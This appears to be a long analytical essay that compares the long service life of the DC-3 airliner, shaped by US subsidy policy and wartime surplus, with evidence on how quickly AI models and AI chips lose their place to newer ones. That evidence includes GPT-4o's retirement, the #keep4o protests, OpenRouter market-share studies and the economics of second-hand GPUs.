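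Other local airlines did the same, and by 1949 the great majority of their aircraft were DC-3s. That year their flights carried an average of 5.64 passengers in about 20 seats. The same number would have filled less than two-thirds of the seats in an Electra. At the running cost and invented fare used earlier, a DC-3 with that load would have taken in 28 cents a mile, and the government would have had to cover the other 43 cents of the running cost.

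Eads blames the way the Board paid the subsidy. At first the Board paid each airline an "open" rate, which covered its operating costs and the interest on its debts. When they later negotiated a final rate, the Board could reject costs it considered wasteful, and it allowed the airline a 7% return on its investment. But the airline had already spent the money by then, and a demand for repayment could have bankrupted it. The Board was reluctant to risk that, so in practice it paid whatever the service cost.

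This gave an airline little reason to replace a DC-3 with a more efficient aircraft. If a new aircraft had saved it $50,000 a year, its subsidy would have fallen by about $50,000 as well, and the airline would still have had to raise the money to buy it. Borrowing was expensive because investors could not tell how much of the subsidy the airline would finally keep. Old aircraft therefore suited local airlines, which cared a great deal about an aircraft's price and very little about its running costs.

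An outclassed AI model could stay in use for the same reason. A company that passes its computing bill on to a client saves nothing by moving to a cheaper model, but it has to pay for the switch with its own money.

The Board also favoured DC-3 operators when it decided which airlines could continue. The first certificates lasted three years. Florida Airways, which flew eight-passenger Beechcraft, lost its certificate in 1949, while Pioneer got another four years in 1950. The Board compared the government's payments to each airline with what the airline earned from passengers and freight, and Pioneer did much better. In March 1948 the government paid Pioneer about $16 per passenger, roughly half what it paid Florida Airways.

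But most of Pioneer's passengers flew between cities that other airlines also served, and only 1,012 of its 6,251 passengers that month were going to or from a town that depended on it. If the subsidy was meant for passengers like these, it cost $99 for each one on Pioneer and $50 on Florida Airways. The Board kept the airline that was better at competing with the large carriers, and it went on applying the same test. According to Eads, it never renewed a local airline that didn't fly DC-3s, and never refused one that flew them and offered service like the large carriers'. He suspects that neither Pioneer nor Florida Airways deserved renewal.

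### Pioneer gives up its new aircraft

The subsidy did not reward local airlines for keeping costs down, and it encouraged them to buy larger and more comfortable aircraft if the Board would pay. Pioneer tried this in the early 1950s, replacing its DC-3s with Martin 2-0-2s, mainly to match the large airlines on the routes where they competed. Everyone involved accepted that the Martins would need a substantially larger subsidy, at least for a while.

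In 1953 the Board refused to pay it. Pioneer had to get rid of the Martins and go back to DC-3s, and soon afterwards it merged with Continental, one of its large competitors. Eads writes that Pioneer "reacquired its DC-3s", but it cannot have recovered all of them, because at least one went to the Air Force in 1952 and later became one of Miami Valley Aviation's freighters.

In this case a regulator's decision about money put an outclassed aircraft back into service after its owner had replaced it. This strongly supports the view that circumstances kept the DC-3 flying, but the case was exceptional. Eads knows of no other in which the Board held firm against an aircraft that was too large. Congress and the industry severely criticised the Board, and in later cases it approved higher subsidies for bigger aircraft.

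Airlines and the Board agreed throughout the 1950s that the DC-3 needed a successor. Most local airlines that gave up the DC-3 bought second-hand piston airliners with 36 to 50 seats, which were cheap to buy but expensive to run. Eads dates the first real replacement, a new aircraft of about the same size, to 1965, when Lake Central Airlines began flying the French Nord 262, of which it bought ten.

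The airlines blamed the manufacturers for the delay. Eads replies that manufacturers soon produced many small designs once air taxi companies, which received no subsidy, showed they would buy them. This is good evidence that demand mattered, but it does not prove that a manufacturer could have built an equally attractive aircraft in 1949, since suitable small turboprop engines became available only in the 1960s.

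### The same subsidy helped to remove it

In March 1961 the Board began paying subsidies at rates it set in advance. An airline that cut its costs below the average could keep at least part of the saving, and its income became steadier, so it could borrow more cheaply. The airlines' response fits Eads's argument. Fitting turboprops to a Convair, one of the larger piston airliners, cost $500,000 to $600,000 and saved about $175,000 a year, so it paid for itself in about three years, before interest. Frontier Airlines placed the first firm order for the Convair 580, the successful version, in November 1963. By the end of 1968 the local airlines had converted all their Convairs.

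The DC-3 disappeared from their fleets over the same period, falling from two-thirds of their miles in 1960 to 36% in 1963 and none by the end of 1969. It lost much of its work to other old aircraft that carried more passengers and earned more subsidy. Until 1963 the new rates happened to favor large aircraft, and the airlines acquired more than 120 big piston airliners between 1960 and the end of that year. The timing of the DC-3's decline is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the old subsidy had been keeping it in service.

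Many of the towns were still too small for these aircraft. In 1954, when nearly all their aircraft were DC-3s, the local airlines served 197 towns that each had fewer than 20 departing passengers a day. In 1969 they still served 165 such towns, with aircraft that averaged 65 seats. In 1959, adding a stop with two round trips a day cost an airline at least $65,000 a year with a DC-3 and $115,000 with a Convair. At the average fare of $13.25, the airline needed about 4,900 passengers a year to cover that cost with a DC-3, and about 8,700 with a Convair.

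The DC-3 was much the cheaper aircraft on these routes, but subsidy helped to push it out. A 1964 study for the Federal Aviation Agency found that airlines on thinly travelled routes should still, in 1975, be using aircraft with under 40 seats more than they had used the DC-3 in 1963. Subsidy had first led airlines to fly the DC-3 on routes that suited a nine-seat aircraft, and later to replace it with even larger ones.

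### Flying without a subsidy

The nonscheduled companies show that operators could also make money flying DC-3s without this support. They lived on freight and cheap passenger fares, and a number of them did well enough to alarm the large airlines, according to *Time*. The Board worked against them, announcing that any such company using aircraft heavier than 10,000 pounds, which included the DC-3, would need its permission to stay in business. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *About the Non-Skeds* says the Board enforced a cartel that protected the existing airlines. Some nonscheduled companies received public money through military contracts, but as payment for particular flights, not to cover their losses.

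American subsidies for small-town flights cannot explain the DC-3's use abroad either. Many foreign airlines had help from their own governments, so their use of the DC-3 does not prove that it was profitable everywhere. But it seems unlikely that subsidies alone kept the same aircraft in service under so many governments with different policies. Miami Valley Aviation was still making money flying urgent freight in DC-3s around 2000, three decades after the last local service airline had given up its own.

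The surplus had a much longer effect than the subsidy because it determined how many aircraft there were to wear out and strip for parts. Without the war, Douglas might have built little more than the 607 civil aircraft it completed. If 1.2% of those were still flying, the same proportion as for the whole family, there would be seven DC-3s left. Dealers would have had far fewer derelicts to strip, and engine shops would have had too few customers to keep their skills. The DC-3's simple structure made it easy to repair, but owners could keep repairing it for so long only because the war had left thousands of others.

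## The case that old AI models will stay in use

Unlike a DC-3, an AI model never needs spare parts, but it is less obvious that people will keep wanting to run an old one. Some people expect that they will, based partly on the history of older machines and partly on what AI users already do.

### Old technologies beside new ones

In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton (2008) argues that we pay too much attention to when people invented things and too little to when they used them. Use typically peaks decades after invention. Steam power, the symbol of the industrial revolution, mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, and the world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1950 or 1900. A review in the London Review of Books (2007) cites Edgerton's example that the German army still had 1.2 million horses in 1945.

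His closest parallel to the DC-3 is the B-52 bomber. In March 2004 NASA flew the X-43A, an experimental unmanned aircraft, for ten seconds at about seven times the speed of sound, and newspapers presented the flight as the latest step in a century of progress. A B-52 built in the 1950s carried the X-43A into the air. The same B-52 had carried the X-15 rocket planes between 1959 and 1968. Boeing built no B-52s after 1962, but according to the London Review of Books, B-52s dropped 31% of all American bombs in the first Gulf War.

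Edgerton starts from the fact that nearly every technology has alternatives. People use so many paper-clips because, for many purposes, a paper-clip is slightly better than a pin or a staple. To find out what a technology is worth, one has to compare it with the next best way of doing the same job. Edgerton cites Robert Fogel, who compared American railways with canals and horse-drawn wagons and estimated that the railways had raised the country's output in 1890 by less than 5%.

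The same comparison can favour an old AI model. Suppose a model already files 98% of a company's invoices correctly. A frontier model can improve on that by at most two percentage points, however good it is at mathematics.

Many of Edgerton's examples, though, are kinds of technology rather than particular designs. Horses were still in use in 1945, for example, but the individual animals were not old. People could likewise use chatbots for a century without any one model version lasting two years. The B-52 and the DC-3 are better precedents because the same airframes stayed in use, but both are famous for being unusual. Edgerton also writes that most inventions never find a use, and that digital computers did replace analogue ones in the 1960s. His examples show that long survival is common enough to need no special explanation, but not how likely any one machine is to last.

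The London Review of Books complains that Edgerton only indirectly explains why old technologies are still so common. One explanation it considers, and attributes to him, is that inventors have already made the easy inventions and now mostly refine what exists. If that is the reason, his history is a poor guide to AI models, which are still improving quickly. The case that old models will stay in use needs a reason that applies even when new models are much better.

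### What an old model is worth

One such cause is taste. In *Old models*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2025) discussed a newsletter's claim that 99% of demand moves to the best new model as soon as it appears. The claim felt true to him, but he distrusted that feeling. He was still using a ten-year-old iMac because it did everything he needed, not to make a point. He did not know how much people used old models, but noted that some people at Anthropic and Google knew.

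Later the same month, Sloan asked in *What's an old AI model worth?* (2025) how much the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet would sell for if Anthropic put them on sale. Anthropic had just retired the model, and some of its admirers had held a funeral for it. Sloan was sure the price was between $100,000 and $100 million, but could not narrow it further.

A large model is expensive to operate as well as to buy, which made him think of people who buy aeroplanes. But he does not mention the DC-3 or predict that models will last as long as aircraft do. By the end of the essay he suggests that models are perhaps more like films, because film studios also spend hundreds of millions of dollars on something that quickly loses most of its value.

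A newer aircraft can carry an old one's freight, but a newer film doesn't replace an old one, so if models are like films, progress won make a favourite one redundant. Sloan thinks each model has "an identifiable grain", and he sometimes uses a couple of five-year-old models because he prefers their output, although he knows they are worse by the usual standards. But his is only one writer's taste, and a preference for a certain kind of prose matters more to a novelist than to someone filing invoices. Most old films also have hardly any audience. Passengers who book flights on the Melbourne DC-3 out of affection keep one aircraft flying a few hours a month, and taste alone might keep an old model in use on about the same scale.

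### The cost of changing

The cost of switching could keep many more users on old models, including those who have no attachment to them. In an example with invented figures, a business pays $2 per million tokens, the fragments of words by which providers measure and charge for text. A newer model would do the same work for 70% less, but the business would first have to spend $4,000 testing it. A business that uses *q* million tokens a month would save 1.4*q* dollars a month and recover the cost of the test after 4,000/(1.4*q*) months.

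| Tokens used in a month | Monthly bill for the old model | Monthly saving from the new one | Time to recover $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $100 | $70 | 57 months |
| 500 million | $1,000 | $700 | 5.7 months |
| 5 billion | $10,000 | $7,000 | 17 days |

The smallest user has little reason to switch models, even if prices fall further. It spends only $100 a month, so even a free replacement would take 40 months to recover the cost of the test. Another new model would probably appear long before then, and the business would have to decide again. For a business that expects to change models every year, the test is worth paying for only if it uses at least 238 million tokens a month. A smaller user would do better to skip several generations and pay for one test instead of four or five.

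Because light users stay with the old model, it can keep most of its customers while losing much of its traffic. If 99 users of the smallest kind and one of the largest all followed the table's recommendations, half the tokens would move to the new model within weeks, but 99% of the customers would stay with the old one. A collapse in an old model's share of traffic therefore would not show that people had stopped using it.

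The example assumes the two models do equally good work. If the new one made fewer mistakes and so saved the smallest user two hours of staff time a month, at $40 an hour, the wait would fall from 57 months to 27. Many small users would also check the answers to a few typical requests and switch the same afternoon, instead of spending $4,000 on a test.

Retirement is a more serious difficulty. Once a provider sets a date for withdrawing a hosted model, its customers will have to test a replacement, and keeping the old model until then only postpones the expense.

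### Old models that developers still download

Developers who keep their own copies do not have that problem, and some old models are still popular with them. Hugging Face is a website where anyone can download open-weight models. Dave Friedman analysed its 3,000 most popular models on 9 July 2026 in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from 2021, with 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, 9.1% of the total. In the same month, Hugging Face showed 95.3 million downloads for the basic version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A Hugging Face list from May showed 33 million for CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching pictures with words.

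Friedman explains that Hugging Face adds one to these numbers whenever a computer requests certain files belonging to a model, including automated and repeat requests, so they don't show how many people use it. Some requests only retrieve information about a file, without downloading it. At 255.4 million in 30 days, computers were requesting all-MiniLM-L6-v2 about 98 times a second. A program that restarts every hour and fetches the model each time would add 720 to the monthly figure, so about 355,000 such programs could account for all of it.

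This inflation matters less for judging whether old models stay in use than it would for counting users. A program that fetches a model every hour is evidence that somebody set it up and has not replaced it. Some of these programs will be automatic software tests that do no useful work with the model, but it is unlikely that all of them are. The count can also miss use, because a copy that someone downloaded in an earlier month and still uses adds nothing to this month's figure.

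All-MiniLM-L6-v2 is an embedding model. It turns a piece of text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search program runs every document through the model in advance and stores the lists in an index. When somebody types a query, the program converts the query too and looks for the lists closest to it. Lists from two different models can't be compared, so a company that adopts a new model has to process every document again.

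In *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 256M downloads*, the developer morinaga (2026) gives this as the reason the model has lasted. Its rival bge-m3 scores higher on tests in several languages but has 36 million downloads, a seventh as many. For many teams the old model is accurate enough, and changing it is not worth the trouble. In the invented example the heaviest users had the most reason to leave, but with an embedding model the company with the largest archive also has the most to redo.

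That is one practitioner's opinion, not a survey, and it cannot be the whole explanation. Morinaga uses the model to spot duplicate article titles because it runs free on an ordinary computer, while the commercial alternatives charge for each use. That would be a good reason to choose it today, even without an old index to protect. The count is also no longer growing, contrary to what morinaga says, though a steady count is still remarkable for a five-year-old model. Hugging Face showed 260 million in May 2026 and slightly less in both July and August.

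This is weak evidence about chatbots, because only one of the ten most downloaded models in Friedman's sample was listed as a text generator. The others were mainly small models that each do one narrow job, such as measuring similarity or ranking search results. For such jobs, it is easy to define what is good enough, and a more capable model may add little. As with aircraft, only a few models last, and most open-weight models find few users in the first place. TheCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of the open-weight models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads.

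A model can also stay in use because it is built into another product. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to be stored on the phone. No provider can switch that model off remotely, and it may well stay in use until the farmer updates the program or replaces the phone. The maker of an approved medical product would have a further reason to keep its model unchanged if a change meant new tests for the regulator. A long service life is plausible in both cases, but neither example shows how long such models last.

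### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, returns and leaves again

The best-known attempt to keep an old model in use involved GPT-4o, a hosted model. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), only the original ChatGPT model might have been the default for longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Wu reports that the launch demonstration included a eulogy that OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write for itself.

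Users protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model. OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The first reason is the effort of switching models, and the second is very close to what Sloan calls grain.

The restored GPT-4o differed somewhat from the service people had lost. In late September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, regardless of which model the user had selected. Users who valued GPT-4o as a confidant cared most about these conversations.

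On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would again withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with several other models. It said that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. It withdrew the models fifteen days later, on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that users' existing conversations would continue on newer models. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, where different retirement dates applied.

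OpenAI did not say which users it had counted to reach the 0.1% figure. If it counted everyone who used ChatGPT, it included many people on free accounts, and the subscribers whose complaints had brought GPT-4o back would have been a small minority even if all of them had chosen it. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Low use may not have been OpenAI's only motive. Wu notes that the company had already presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance.

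Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument that old models will stay in use. GPT-4o had been the default for well over a year, but less than six months after it lost that position, one user in a thousand was choosing it each day. Part of the reason is that OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, so ChatGPT users had to deliberately switch back to GPT-4o, whereas a DC-3 owner who does nothing still has the same plane.

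### What the Keep4o users asked for

Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original posts that carried the hashtag on the social network X between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the final withdrawal in February. Wu defined categories of theme, reason and demand, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into them. The sorting left 57,419 posts that were clear enough to analyse.

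About 40% of the posts included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes. A post could count towards two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
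| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

The last row is the closest to an ordinary switching cost, and it is the smallest. Even in that row, 63% of the posts also appealed to trust or a relationship. These users thought that the new models were not the same thing, and the expense of testing a new model was not their main worry. Only 2.3% of all the posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

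Nearly half the posts made a specific demand. In 46% of those, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them, and in 42% they asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. In 21%, they objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available, such as the switching that Turley had confirmed. In about 12%, they wanted a fairer transition, with more notice or a better substitute.

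The study shows what committed supporters chose to say in public. As Wu acknowledges, it cannot show what GPT-4o's users in general thought, and people who moved to GPT-5 without complaint had no reason to use the hashtag. The percentages are also provisional. Wu compared how five AI models and one person sorted the reasons in a sample of 200 posts. Agreement on the six categories in the table was between 0.61 and 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable but leaves many doubtful cases. Wu had not yet run the same checks on themes and demands.

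The obvious objection to this case is that the users who protested to keep GPT-4o lost. Counting from the launch of GPT-5, their protest kept it in ChatGPT for about six months, or nearly eight for customers with Custom GPTs. OpenAI had brought the model back because customers complained, and it remained free to change its mind. Pioneer Airlines had less choice when it went back to the DC-3, because a regulator would not pay for anything newer. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, one of the successors it had offered these users, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

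Attachment and inertia can therefore delay the end of a hosted model, but they did not prevent it here. Developers who rely on BERT have never had to campaign to keep it, because they have the weights. Releasing GPT-4o's weights was the one concession that OpenAI could not have taken back. Only 976 of the Keep4o posts, 3.5% of those that made a demand, asked for long-term preservation or an independent way to run the model, such as a release of its weights.

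## The case that old AI models lose their place within months

Few ChatGPT users were still choosing GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it, partly because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default. A market that sells old and new versions side by side, and makes customers choose between them, would be a better test of demand. OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, comes close. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records to measure how fast a version loses business to newer ones. Its results are the strongest evidence that old models do not last.

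### What the study measures

OpenRouter resells access to models from nearly every large developer. A software company connects to it once and can then change models by editing one piece of text in its program. The company pays the model developer's posted price plus a small fee.

The marketplace publishes the number of tokens each model processes. Zhang and colleagues built a weekly record of these counts from 437 copies of its pages saved in the Internet Archive, and took the last 22 weeks from OpenRouter's data service. The record covers 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, during which the marketplace grew from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion.

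A version's revenue share is its weekly revenue (tokens multiplied by price) divided by all the money customers spent on models that week. Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so the study counts time from its fourth week on sale. It classes a version as frontier if, at release, it ranked in the top tenth of available versions on capability tests from the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis. The study could follow 62 frontier versions for at least 26 weeks. A version's weights never change, so any loss of share is obsolescence.

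### Half the share gone in twelve weeks

The median frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of that starting point and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4% of its starting share left. Other calculations put the first-year loss between 91% and 97%. The 91% figure covers only the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, so it leaves out those that disappeared sooner.

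Even a dominant model could lose its share quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of spending on OpenRouter in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although its own price had not changed. GPT-4o's share reached 18% but was below 1% a year after the model's launch.

The cause of the decline is harder to establish because new models appear so often. The study follows one leading version from each of four developers, and each version faced 48 to 74 releases of comparable or better rivals. On average, a version's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after such a release, but it also fell by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without one. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of any single rival by comparing a version's share before and after that rival's release.

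Zhang and colleagues instead work out which models gained the business that each version lost. They assume that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, do not themselves become more or less attractive, so any fall in their combined share measures how much the competition has improved. On this basis, newer versions from other developers took 84% of the lost share and the developer's own newer versions took 14%. If customers find it easier to switch between one developer's models than to change developers, the developer's own newer versions may account for about a third of the decline, but rivals remain the main cause.

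The estimate of how much of the decline is due to rivals is less certain than the decline itself, because it rests on 28 versions and depends on the choice of reference group. If the reference group includes only versions at least a year old, the part due to rivals drops to 53%, and nearly half the decline looks like a loss of the version's own appeal. This alternative is less reliable than the main estimate because few versions were that old in the early part of the data. In any case, an old version's prospects are much the same whichever company replaces it.

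Developers hold their positions far better than their models do. Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, but it kept its lead by repeatedly releasing new versions of its models.

### A formula for the decline

Zhang and Zhang, in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, an earlier theoretical paper, had argued that a model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals. The later study turns this idea into a formula. A version loses share at a yearly rate of

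*d* = *θ*(1 − *s*)*g*

where *θ* is the sensitivity of demand to capability, *s* is the version's own market share, and *g* is the yearly growth in its rivals' capability. After a year, the version keeps a fraction e^(−*d*) of the share it started with.

The study measures capability in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely the models on sale differ. It estimates *θ* at 2.74, so a model one standard deviation better than an otherwise identical rival gets about fifteen times as much business. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version had 1.6% of the market. The version's share therefore declines at a rate of 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03, or about 2.78 a year. At that rate, it should lose half its share in about thirteen weeks and have e^(−2.78), or about 6%, of it left after a year.

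That is close to what happened. By the paper's accounting, the gains of other models would have left a version with about 8% of its share. The agreement is encouraging because *θ* comes from comparing different models on sale at the same time, not from tracking models over time. The formula also predicts the rate of decline correctly on average across twelve kinds of use, although it is wrong about some of them.

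If rivals improved only half as fast, the same version would keep 25% of its share after a year instead of 6%. If they stopped improving, it would lose no share. The DC-3 came close to the second case, because the efficiency of propeller airliners rose little after 1935. The case for rapid obsolescence therefore depends on rivals continuing to improve quickly.

### New models bring prices down

Customers who stay with an old model also miss out on falling prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. At that rate, work that cost $100 at the start of a year would cost $29 at the end for a customer who switched to the cheapest model with the same capability.

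Customers saved money by moving to new models, and hardly any of this fall came from price cuts on existing ones. Developers changed a version's posted price in only 3.5% of the weeks it was on sale. Weighted by use, the prices of existing versions rose by about 11% a year, mainly because the developers of two popular models raised their introductory prices.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a separate study of the same market, found slower declines. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or falls of 47% and 36% a year. The results probably differ because the studies hold different things constant. An economy model of 2026 is much more capable than one of 2024, so the price of a fixed level of ability falls faster than the price of an economy model.

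The DC-3 kept flying partly because used ones became cheaper until somebody found them worth buying. Old hosted models usually lack this advantage, because they stay at their original price while better models are released at lower prices. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, a customer who keeps a model for a year ends up paying more than three times the going rate for the same ability.

### A smaller share of a larger market

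A model can lose nearly all its market share and still have plenty of users if the market grows fast enough. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Suppose a version starts with 5% of a market worth $100 million a year. If its share drops to 0.4% while the market grows to $1.2 billion, its annual revenue only falls from $5 million to $4.8 million.

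Similarly, the median revenue of the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year fell by just 8%. Since their prices had barely moved, they were probably processing almost as much text as when they were new.

But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers, perhaps because customers were moving to the marketplace from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation using the developers' revenue growth. A version would have lost 78% of its revenue if its market had grown at OpenAI's rate, roughly threefold a year, and 67% at Anthropic's rate, about 4.5-fold a year.

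Those losses are large but much smaller than 96%, and they would leave a version with between a fifth and a third of its original revenue after a year. Share is the right measure for an investor comparing a model with newer ones, but the amount of revenue is a better guide to whether people still use it. The case for rapid obsolescence is weaker by that measure.

Even that amount may overstate how well old models last, because it excludes those withdrawn within the year. The median fall on OpenRouter also depends on which models count as frontier versions. It is 39%, rather than 8%, when each model is compared only with others released in the same week.

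### Why programmers leave sooner than translators

OpenRouter sorts part of its traffic by purpose, so the study could also measure how quickly frontier versions lose their share of the tokens used for each purpose.

| Use | Part of sorted traffic | Time to lose half the share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks |
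| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measured decline |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |

Old models lose their place fastest in programming, which also has the most demanding customers. A program that writes code fails when its model makes a mistake, so a more capable model is worth switching to as soon as it is available. In 2026, the token-weighted average age of the model versions used for programming was nine weeks, and versions more than a year old did 0.2% of the work.

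For translation, the average age was 25 weeks, and versions more than a year old did 12% of the work. Many of these customers may already have a model that is good enough, like the business whose model correctly files 98% of its invoices. The formula wrongly predicts that a version would lose half its share of translation in about 22 weeks. Zhang and colleagues point out that customers keep adopting a translation model for most of its first year, so a later decline may not yet show in the figures.

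Translation and health, the uses where models are replaced most slowly, together account for less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic, and the overall result largely reflects programming. An old model could last much longer in a hospital or a translation agency than the overall figure suggests.

### The customers who are missing

OpenRouter attracts software developers who want to be able to switch between models. It doesn't include large companies with negotiated contracts or consumer products such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect the large companies to move more slowly because they have to test a new model within their own systems. In consumer products, use of old models may decline at least as fast as on OpenRouter, because the developer usually changes the default model for everyone when it releases a new one.

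The records also omit people who run models on their own computers, so the continuing popularity of the 2021 embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 does not contradict the study.

Revenue figures also depend mostly on the heaviest users, so they would barely change if light users stayed with an old model. To study customers individually, Zhang and colleagues collected the public usage pages of 277 applications that buy models through OpenRouter. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace. In the median application, a version then lost half its share in about ten weeks, so the result does not depend only on a few large customers.

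But that median comes from applications that had each used at least five frontier versions. It would exclude a small firm that connected one model to its website in 2024 and never switched to another. The study gives good evidence about customers who pay attention to new models, but very little about firms like this one.

### Newer models on the same old chips

Keeping an old DC-3 saved its owner the capital cost of a new aircraft, but there is no similar saving with an old AI model. Even someone who runs an open-weight model on owned or rented computer chips can usually run newer weights on the same chips.

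In an example from September 2026, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares the cost of running two open-weight models on the A100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, costs about $0.28 per million tokens of output, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, costs $0.12. The newer model uses only 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, while Llama 2 uses all 70 billion. The owner of an A100 could therefore switch to a much more capable model and cut the cost per token by more than half, without buying anything.

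Both figures assume that the chips are always busy, and the Llama 2 figure is an estimate. Ornn also sells data on chip prices. Still, the difference in the number of weights each model uses makes the direction of the result believable. Some old chips lack the memory or software for a particular new model, so their owners may have to keep an older one. This is less of a problem for the A100 than for much smaller devices such as phones.

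An old chip is therefore more like a surplus DC-3 than an old model is. Newer chips outperform it, but it still works and sells second-hand for a fraction of its original price.

### A computer made of discarded chips

In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a computer they built entirely from second-hand parts, including 128 Nvidia V100 chips, and ran for a year. A V100 cost $10,000 when new and $60 in March 2026. At that month's prices, the whole machine would have cost about $22,000 to build, while a new system with eight Nvidia B200 chips cost about $600,000.

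Old V100 chips are cheap to buy but use far more electricity than newer chips for the same work, so whether they save money depends on what they run. Running a Llama model with 8 billion weights on V100s cost $0.0017 per million tokens, counting chips and electricity over three years at American power prices. The H100, a chip from 2022, cost several times as much. But for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, V100s cost $0.26 per million tokens and H100s cost $0.09. These tests used work that suited the old machine. On ordinary conversations with the smaller model, its 128 V100s together were only half as fast as a single B200.

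Those costs are for chips in constant use. The replacement rule suggests that low use should favour old chips, as it favoured the DC-3, and the figures from Cao and colleagues support this. Sixteen V100s cost $960 and could produce about 18 billion tokens in three years with the larger model, using around $3,600 of electricity. Eight H100s would need less than $300 of electricity for the same work, but the chips alone would cost $148,000. A light user would therefore spend much less by buying V100s than H100s, but could also avoid the capital cost by renting newer chips for a few hours at a time.

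Breakdowns were not a serious problem. Cao and colleagues recorded 58 faults in the year and fixed 50 of them with a reset or restart. The other eight needed a replacement part, and only one of those parts was a V100. The team had tested the chips beforehand and rejected unsuitable ones, so a buyer who skipped that step might see more faults.

### How long chips stay in paid use

Cloud companies, which rent out computers, have kept Nvidia's chips in service for about as long as the DC-3 flew the main airline routes before the big carriers began to replace it. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google and Microsoft stopped offering the K80 after about seven years. Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight years, and Google withdrew the P100 after nine, in September 2026. All of these chips still worked. Nvidia had dropped the V100's generation from the new release of its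 main software in August 2025, much as Boeing ended its support for the DC-3. Cao and colleagues worked around their machine's limitations partly by writing their own software.

Old chips also move to easier work, as old airliners did. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that developers stopped using Nvidia's V100 and its successors to train the largest models a median of 3.9 years after release. The French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its chips intensively for five or six years, then for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that a chip can keep its value by moving to less demanding tasks.

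Investors disagree about how long this can go on, because large technology companies usually assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. The investor Michael Burry claimed in November 2025 that this assumption would hide $176 billion of lost value between 2026 and 2028. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), makes a similar case. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips run models four to five times as fast as the H100, so a three-year-old chip may be uneconomic even if it works perfectly. Rents in December 2025 seemed to support this argument. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) put the fall in H100 rents at 70%, from more than $8 an hour to about $2.50.

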